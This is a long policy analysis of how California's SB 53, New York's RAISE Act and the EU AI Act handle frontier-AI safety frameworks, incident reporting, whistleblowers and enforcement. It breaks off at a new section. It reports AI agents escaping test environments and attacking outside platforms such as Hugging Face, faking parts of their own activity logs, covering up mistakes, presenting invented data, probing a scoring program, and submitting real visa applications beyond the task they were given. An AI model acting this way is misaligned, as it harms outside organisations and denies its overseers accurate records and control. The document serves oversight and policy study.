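A company that makes precise promises runs a greater legal risk than one that makes vague ones. Suppose one developer promises in its safety framework that two outside firms will try to break the safeguards of any model that scores above 60% on a biology test. A rival promises only "appropriate testing where warranted". Both release models that score 70%, and neither brings in an outside firm. The first developer has broken its framework and could be fined. The rival can argue that it followed its own, even though its model poses the same danger to the public. The first developer's lawyers therefore have a good reason to recommend vaguer wording.

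Many frameworks were already vague when researchers graded them in 2025. The Attorney General could perhaps argue that a framework with almost no content does not "describe" the company's approach, as the Act requires. But the Act does not specify how much detail is enough, and Singer and colleagues list this among the choices California still has to make.

A company can also weaken a precise plan. SB 53 requires it to publish a justification for the change but sets no standard for that justification. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and the Act allowed this as long as the company published the new policy and its reasons. Because a company has 30 days to publish a change, it could release a model under a revised framework before anyone outside the company has read it. The Act does not settle which version binds the company during that period.

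### Who the law covers

The compute threshold can become too high or too low as training methods and chip prices change. If developers learn to build today's best models with half the computing power, a dangerous model could stay below 10²⁶ operations. If chips become much cheaper, the threshold will cover companies well behind the frontier that the legislature wanted to exempt. The EU sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's, and neither number marks a known point at which models become dangerous.

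A revenue test can miss a well-funded company with little revenue. A start-up might raise several billion dollars from investors and train a leading model before it has any customers. It would be a frontier developer, but it would not have to publish a framework and could not be fined under the Act. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue passes $500 million in February 2027 does not become a large developer until January 2028. It could release several models before then.

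California's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027. The department can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. SB 1047 would have let a state agency update the compute threshold by regulation, which is quicker but gives unelected officials more power over who has to comply.

A regulator may not even be able to establish that the law applies. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and private companies need not publish their revenue. Suppose a company has published nothing, and an official estimates from its chips and training time that its model took between 0.7 × 10²⁶ and 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The company has no duties under SB 53 if the lower figure is right but is already breaking the law if the higher one is, and only the company has the records to show which.

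The legislature was aware of this problem. The Act, in AGORA's copy, requires the Department of Technology to aim for definitions that outsiders can verify. New York's register should also help by giving officials a list to start from, but it still relies on companies to identify themselves.

A substantially modified model also needs a new transparency report. Each large developer has to explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so in practice the company helps define when its own duty to report begins.

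### Models that stay inside the company

A developer must publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a model, which the Act defines as making it available to a third party. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A company can therefore use its most capable model internally for months to write code or conduct research without publishing anything about it. The public may know how the company approaches internal risks in general, since the framework has to cover them, but not what the company found when it assessed that model.

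The state knows somewhat more, because it receives the confidential summaries. But the company conducts the assessment, writes the summary and can propose its own schedule. If the summary omits an important test, the Office of Emergency Services has no other source to check it against unless an employee speaks up. There are sound security reasons for keeping the summaries secret, but secrecy also prevents outside experts from pointing out what is missing.

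This gap became a practical problem in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At least one of the models had not been released. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI disclosed it anyway and has since asked the state for a stronger law.

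### What a weak plan still provides

Supporters of California's approach can concede most of these weaknesses and still defend it. Before 2026, a company that broke a published safety promise risked little more than bad publicity. Now the promise is binding, and lying about whether the company has kept it is a separate violation. A company that weakens its plan must publish the change and its reasons, so legislators can compare the new version with the old one and with competitors' plans. If they later decide to set minimum standards, they will have several years of plans to learn from.

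This is a good argument for having the law, but the law only works if the company's plan contains something specific enough to enforce. The first public allegation of a breach depended on whether the plan was that specific.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework calls for special safeguards at this level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

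OpenAI denied any violation. It acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous" but said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company had explained this reading in the system card published with the model. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts agreed.

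Critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release.

SB 53 required OpenAI to publish its framework, so anyone can join the argument about the wording, as the law's supporters hoped. The argument about autonomy is much harder for outsiders to settle. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests, so its case for leaving out the safeguards rested on its own judgement.

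OpenAI also treated uncertainty about cyber capability and autonomy differently. It explains in the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card that it had no definitive evidence of High cyber capability but adopted the rating as a precaution because it could not rule it out. For autonomy, it accepted the lack of a positive result as sufficient. If it had been equally cautious about both, it might have needed the extra safeguards even on its own reading. A framework can reasonably set different standards of proof for different abilities, but to restrain the company, it must state them clearly before a model is ready for release.

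The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No official finding on the complaint was public by mid-November 2026, so it remains unclear whether a company can rely on its own interpretation of an ambiguous promise. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it.

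California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". SB 53 was written to punish similar conduct, but the complaint's title page cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

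The older laws have some advantages for the state. It is asking the court for injunctions, which could force OpenAI to change how it tests its models, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines. But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* puts the penalties sought at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, a small fraction of SB 53's maximum. The court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

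## Incident reports and whistleblowers

The laws that bind a company to its safety plan also require it to report serious incidents to the authorities. An incident can be harder to hide than a bad test result because it may have a victim. When OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools) attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had its own records of the break-in and told the public before OpenAI did. But a victim may not notice an attack or know whose agent carried it out, so regulators still depend heavily on the company's report and on how the law defines which incidents must be reported.

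### What counts as a reportable incident

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) found that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a "critical safety incident" identically. If someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model, the developer must report it only if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, but only if it reaches SB 53's high threshold for casualties or property damage.

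Deception is the only category of reportable incident that requires no harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. If a foreign state stole the weights of an unreleased model, the developer would often have no duty to report it, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

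Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents". An incident qualifies if it causes even one death or serious damage to property. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, the category most relevant to the events of 2026.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from 2027) | EU (Article 55) |
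|---|---|---|---|
| Harm required | Death or injury for weight theft and loss of control; mass casualties or $1 billion in damage for catastrophic risk; none for deception | Same as California | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights; on the Commission's reading, also a serious cybersecurity breach |
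| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm; 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New AI office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Near misses | No | No | Only patterns connected to a serious incident |
| Events during tests | Yes, except deception that the test was designed to elicit | Same as California | No general exclusion |
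| Internal deployment | Yes, if the model is above the compute threshold | Same as California | Disputed if the model is not on the EU market |

The EU's deadlines come from the voluntary code of practice, since the Act requires only that companies report "without undue delay". Reports under the code also include much more detail than California requires. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists nine items, including the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement and an analysis of the root cause. The company must update its report every four weeks and file a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. In California, a company must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description. The Office of Emergency Services cannot require a follow-up.

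### Who knew about the 2026 incidents, and when

Several incidents began months before the public heard of them. Anthropic's models got into the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of uploads. OpenAI also detected irregular activity by its agents that month, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A breach of an Australian government health portal followed in June.

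OpenAI's technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that the agents were probably its own and said so publicly the next day. A spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

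The attack was therefore public knowledge for four days before the company responsible recognised it as its own. Reporting deadlines usually run from when a company discovers an incident. Counting from 20 July, a report would have been due in New York by 23 July, in Brussels by 25 July and in California by 4 August, if all three laws had been in force and had covered the attack. A company that monitors its agents poorly has a later deadline, or none if it never discovers the incident.

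| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | How the authorities learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models enter three outside organisations' systems | From April | 30 July | From the company |
| OpenAI's agents flood RubyGems | May | After the Hugging Face attack | Unclear; OpenAI did not report it to the AI Office |
| OpenAI's agents take over a German website | May | 4 September | From the press (Reuters) |
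| Anthropic's model files 20 visa applications | May and August | October | From the company, which told the US government |
| OpenAI's agents breach an Australian government health portal | June | After the Hugging Face attack | Unclear; OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | From the victim, then from OpenAI |
| Meta's models gain access to outside systems | Unclear | Days after OpenAI's disclosure | From the company |

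Google is missing from the table because it had disclosed no comparable incident when KQED surveyed the industry in July. As with the untested developers in Dye's argument, Google may have had nothing to report, may not have looked, or may have chosen to say nothing. No government tester uncovered any of the incidents in the table, though UK testers saw models attack outside targets in simulations.

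The visa applications show that a government can depend on a company's goodwill even when an incident affects the government itself. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice visa form. When that form failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted applications there. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode.

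The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force, responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a disclosure process. Federal agencies also published advice on preparing for incidents, but companies can choose whether to follow it.

A federal process could eventually replace California's. Under the codified text on Counsel Stack, the Office of Emergency Services can recognise federal rules at least as strict as its own, and developers could then comply by following those. The federal rules would not have to require reports to California, so the state might lose the reports it is now entitled to.

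### Why the attack fell below California's threshold

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the attack could only have qualified under the category for deception.

SB 53's exclusion covers tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question. KQED said the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill inside a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably happened outside the exclusion.

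They were less sure in July that the models had deceived OpenAI, because an agent that uses every available means to finish a task isn't necessarily hiding anything. Outside investigators later found that some agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes deception more plausible. The investigators published this finding about two weeks after Snow spoke.

The state's position is strongest on the last condition, that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". A break-in with limited losses falls far short of 50 deaths, though hundreds of agents escaping their developer's controls is arguably the sort of early warning legislators wanted. But the wording leaves the initial judgement to the developer, who may need a long investigation to make it. Arnold and Llerena object that a report is due only once the developer has the information the report is meant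 to produce.

Whether the main model counts as a "frontier model" is also uncertain. LawAI notes that public data does not show whether training it took more than 10²⁶ operations. If it took fewer, the model's actions would not be reportable, however much harm they did.

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is reasonable, since an ordinary data theft at an AI company has little to do with its models. But a model carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and the law's definition of a reportable incident has no category for a cyberattack by a model that causes less than catastrophic damage.

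### What OpenAI told the EU, and whether it had to

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack, though little of that notice is public. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required it to report either incident.

Read literally, the Act's definition of a serious incident probably did not cover the attack. Legislators wrote that definition for AI systems, meaning finished products with a particular use, and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. The only part that plausibly fits the attack is "serious harm to property", but lawyers tend to read property as physical objects, and the agents damaged none.

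The Commission's guidelines support a broader reading. They count serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model" as serious incidents, such as a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. The model is the attacker in that example, so LawAI argues that the wording should also cover a model's attacks on others. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, similarly requires a report when a model's involvement leads to a serious breach. Neither document binds a court or settles how bad a breach must be to count as serious.

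A separate dispute is whether the Act covers models that are not on sale. The Act applies to models on the EU market, but OpenAI said the internal model that did most of the damage was "not intended for public release". GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released it on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. LawAI concludes that Sol's involvement brings the whole incident within the Act, including what the internal model did. If the internal model had acted alone, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker.

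OpenAI also risked little by staying silent in July, because the Commission could not impose penalties until 2 August. It may therefore have given notice out of legal caution, out of goodwill towards a future supervisor, or because the attack was already public. The unreported RubyGems incident fits the last explanation, though legal uncertainty could also explain why it went unreported.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon in November that companies must always report incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. She said OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission has since sent both companies more questions. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes do not know what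 their own agents are doing, a problem that defining incidents cannot fix by itself.

### The August investigations

OpenAI gave two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, access to its records, and their findings came out in late August. About 1,200 agents had found an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's first account suggested that the models were trying to get the answers to their test, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the scoring program worked. A developer that believed the first explanation might hide the answers better and leave the scoring program exposed.

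OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. It also had them agree not to assess how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and repaired the problem.

Those exclusions ruled out many of the questions Arnold and Llerena had said policymakers needed to ask, such as how long the company took to detect the breach and whether earlier incidents should have warned it. The investigation is therefore weak evidence about the company, though it is good evidence about the agents. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but that it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when.

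### Proposals to widen the duty

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major developer to seek changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential data. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

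Such a rule would cover the attack on Hugging Face and perhaps the one on RubyGems, where some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. It would probably not cover the visa applications, because the model used a public form and took no confidential information. It also would not cover a model that escaped its test environment without attacking anyone. The proposal also mentions monitoring, but this would give the state no new information without a duty to report.

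LawAI proposes that developers report a longer list of events when they happen, even if no one is harmed: access to or theft of unreleased weights, a model getting around its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack, and disruption of critical infrastructure. A company can recognise these events without first estimating catastrophic risk. The duty would apply to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those trained with less computing power. The state could also demand records and testimony after an incident.

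Governor Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to propose how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* reports. Their recommendations, released two months later, would expand the list of incidents and cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December.

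The most complete set of proposals is in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara that the research organisation published on the day of Newsom's order. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Require companies to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
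4. Make it possible to trace an agent reliably to whoever is running it.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

The events of the summer support most of this list. With better tracing, Hugging Face could have known on 16 July whose agents had attacked it. Rules on preserving data would help investigators when agents tamper with logs. A required investigation could have covered May as well as July, if someone other than the company had set its scope. Rules on near misses and safe harbours are more difficult, because a badly designed one could make oversight worse.

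### Near misses and overload

A near miss is a dangerous event in which luck or a safeguard prevents harm, so it shows where controls are weak before anyone is harmed. The day before OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that it had paused a different unreleased model, which had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

The difficulty with requiring developers to report near misses is the number of reports. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped tests and exploited outside platforms. *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (Common Dreams, 2026) gives a far larger number for the events under investigation. A near-miss rule could bring in dozens of reports or tens of thousands,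 depending on how legislators draft it.

If companies filed 30,000 reports a year and an official spent an hour on each, the state would need about 17 full-time staff. If each report took a working week to investigate, the state would need more than 650. A government could afford 17 staff, but officials who skim 30,000 reports may well miss a serious incident. Singer and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the choices that California has yet to make.

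Regulators could limit the number of reports by requiring one only when a near miss shows a material increase in risk, which is how LawAI would interpret the EU duty. But that rule would again depend on the kind of judgement that caused trouble in California. For SB 53, LawAI prefers to let developers report whatever they consider important to public safety, in addition to its list of observable events. A company that worries little about its near misses would then report few of them.

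Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring less detail when the law covers more events, and letting a company combine several events in one report. A developer might report an escape from a test environment individually within days, but send a quarterly count of blocked attempts with a few examples. Officials could ask for the records if the count jumped. This seems the most workable answer to overload, although it depends on how the company counts. It also rewards a company for looking less carefully, since it will then report a lower count. LawAI would therefore require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

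Companies already publish some incident reports voluntarily. In mid-September, OpenAI released six reports of "concerning" behaviour, including agents that covered up mistakes and presented invented data as fact, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. Because the company chose which cases to release, they can illustrate a problem but not show how common it is.

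### Aviation's answer, and the risk of impunity

The US aviation industry learned the value of sharing reports of near misses after a crash. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

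The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, collects such warnings from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. They send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before it shares the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waives the penalty for a violation if the pilot did not commit it deliberately, reported it to NASA within ten days and has no other violation on record in the past five years. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Specialists read all of the roughly 100,000 reports the system receives each year but study only some in depth.

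It supplements mandatory accident reporting. A safe harbour for AI developers could work the same way. They would still have to report serious incidents, and protection would encourage them to disclose smaller ones they could otherwise keep quiet.

Companies have an incentive not to report incidents. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and let outsiders investigate, and California then sued the company. Companies may conclude that disclosure is riskier than silence, especially when no victim has noticed. Under the EU's code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which offers mild reassurance. LawAI suggests that the AI Office could go further by responding to companies that report all their incidents with monitoring rather than sanctions.

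However, aviation's protection for people who report incidents does not transfer easily to AI developers. It mostly covers individuals, who have little control over how an airline trains them or maintains its aircraft, whereas a safe harbour for a developer would protect the organisation that decided how to secure its tests. Reports would also be hard to keep anonymous, because there are so few frontier developers that the details of an incident may identify the company.

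A broad safe harbour could give a company immunity simply for filing a report. The FAA's conditions suggest ways to prevent this. Protection could require prompt and complete reporting, and exclude reckless conduct, repeated failures and harm to outsiders. Victims could keep their right to sue. Under such terms, a company could safely report a contained escape but would still be liable for an attack on another company's systems. GovAI recommends only a pilot, which is sensible because nobody knows how many extra reports a safe harbour would produce.

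### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell a regulator what the company has left out of its reports. They may know that a summary omits a failed test or that managers ignored a warning. A regulator that reads only the company's reports cannot discover either.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report dangers to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and brief their directors on the reports at least once a quarter.

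The Act protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw agents escape might not qualify. Contractors and former employees do not qualify, though the state's November recommendations would add them. California's general whistleblower law protects more people, but mainly when they report a breach of the law.

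That leaves a gap for incidents like those of 2026. The state did not require the company to report the RubyGems incident. To be protected by SB 53, an employee who knew about it in May would have needed to connect a flood of software packages with a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. A wider definition of a reportable incident would therefore help whistleblowers too, because more of what they see would be a possible breach of the Act.

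Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to California, according to the bill text reproduced by the law firm Sidley. Victims such as Hugging Face can therefore report incidents themselves, but the same narrow definition applies.

The EU's AI Office opened an online tool for whistleblowers in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and former employees. An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool, but would struggle to enforce that protection against an American employer.

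There is little evidence so far that anyone has used these channels to report a major incident. The Act does not require California's first annual summary of whistleblower reports until 2027. Published accounts of the 2026 incidents credit companies, a victim, journalists and outside researchers with revealing them, though some of the press reports may have come from an employee. The warnings that attracted attention were public. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September over the dangers of AI, and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. Such statements show that insiders are worried, but they contain few of the dates, logs and test results a government would need to act against a particular company.

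## Legal powers to demand information and impose penalties

A regulator with a legal power to demand information can choose its own questions and punish false answers, whereas incident reports and whistleblowers provide only what somebody decides to send. The European Union has the most developed powers of this kind over frontier AI. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order changes and impose fines.

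### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The ten thousand chips would reach this threshold in about 12 days, compared with about four months for California's.

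Unlike California's threshold, the EU's creates only a presumption, so a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it. The Commission can also designate a smaller model. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* lists the criteria for doing so, which include the size of the training dataset and the number of registered users. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will, so this duty can begin during training.

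Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test those models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

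Neither article specifies how much testing is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

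Meta still has to obey the Act, but must show its compliance in some other way. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and warned other companies to expect more requests for information. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the code when setting a fine. Signing therefore has some value even for a company that expects enforcement action.

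According to PPC Land, the AI Office must wait longer, until August 2027, to enforce the rules against models that were on the EU market before August 2025.

### From a question to a recall

The Commission's powers escalate, starting with requests for information. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, allows officials to demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and anything else they need to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible if the answer is wrong.

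EU law often distinguishes between a simple request for information and one made by formal decision. A company may ignore a simple request, but if it replies, it must not mislead. It must reply to a request made by decision. Mondaq explains that the AI Act makes this distinction for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Article 91, which covers models, does not distinguish between the two. Even so, Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office titled its first requests to model providers "Simple request for information".

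The European Commission's *Article 101* suggests that a developer could not safely leave such a request unanswered. It allows a fine when a provider intentionally or negligently fails to comply with an Article 91 request, or answers incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly, and it makes no exception for simple requests. The maximum fine is 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The official text sets this same maximum for withholding information and for breaking the safety duties, although Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover for withholding information. A company that refused could still argue in court that the Commission had used a form of request that EU law usually treats as voluntary.

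If the documents do not settle whether a company complies, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of outside experts, which can issue one by simple majority. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand the model's weights and source code, access to the computers that run it, and as much access as the company's own employees have.

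They can also make the company switch off any logging of how they use the model, so that the company cannot learn which tests they run. This weakens security, since logs also help a company notice theft. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology trade association, called for better protection of model security and stronger rights of defence in response to a draft of the regulation.

*Article 93* lets the European Commission request corrective measures, up to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. If a company offers during talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This could produce results much faster than litigation, provided the offer is specific enough to enforce.

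Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Article 53 and Article 54 (which requires foreign providers to appoint an EU representative), but oddly does not mention Article 55. To order a company to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern". It can fine a company for neglecting Article 55 without that step, but an order to fix the problem may take longer.

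The implementing regulation allows the Commission to act sooner when there is an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence of a breach. It can then impose interim measures, such as ordering a company to keep a model off the EU market. But that order does not stop a company in San Francisco from using the model internally.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can see the evidence, though only its outside lawyers and experts may read the most confidential documents. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission normally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, and every request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years.

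### The requests of August to November 2026

In its guidance on the August change, the European Commission called technical dialogues with providers its "first tool of choice". SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, and other groups wanted it to act faster and urged it to use its powers "with confidence and resolve", Soares reports. On 31 July, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their models' attacks on other organisations, officials said they had not yet decided whether to follow up formally, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

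Published accounts date the first formal requests to 24 August, 29 August or 1 September. The earliest date has the best support. It comes from Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in their dealings with the AI Office. By 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had quoted the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Mondaq's date of 29 August is therefore too late for the first request, though some letters may have gone out then. The Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing on 1 September, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

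The AI Office sent two sets of questions. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, because they had neither published detailed summaries of that data nor joined the informal dialogues. The Commission did not name the recipients at the time.

Virkkunen gave more detail on 9 October, when the scientific panel held a special meeting on models escaping control. She said the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a critic of Anthropic's self-assessment, chairs the panel.

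Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin, who had not independently verified the report, it also said that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. Some later articles called this a formal inquiry, but the Commission had only asked questions.

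Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the previous Friday, 6 November, the AI Office had sent both companies specific questions about the incidents. ECO reports that officials wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. Its unnamed sources dated the questions about the incidents to October, but they may have meant an earlier round of questions or been wrong by a few weeks. Virkkunen's date is safer to use because she gave it on the record.

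| Date in 2026 | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August | First formal requests | Virkkunen confirmed the week; Mätzler gives the day |
| October | Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents | Unnamed sources, according to Bloomberg |
| 6 November | Specific questions to both companies about the incidents | Virkkunen, on the record |
| December, or January 2027 | Formal proceedings against both companies | Unnamed sources, according to Bloomberg; the Commission confirms only the requests |

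A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would be a step towards a fine, but it would not establish that either company had broken the law. It would also add little to the Commission's ability to investigate, since the implementing regulation lets officials use their other powers before proceedings open.

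The European Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that it would be slow to fine an AI developer. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and took two years to issue its first fine against the company, of €120 million. The Trump administration's hostility to EU penalties on American technology companies may also make Commission officials more cautious.

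### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

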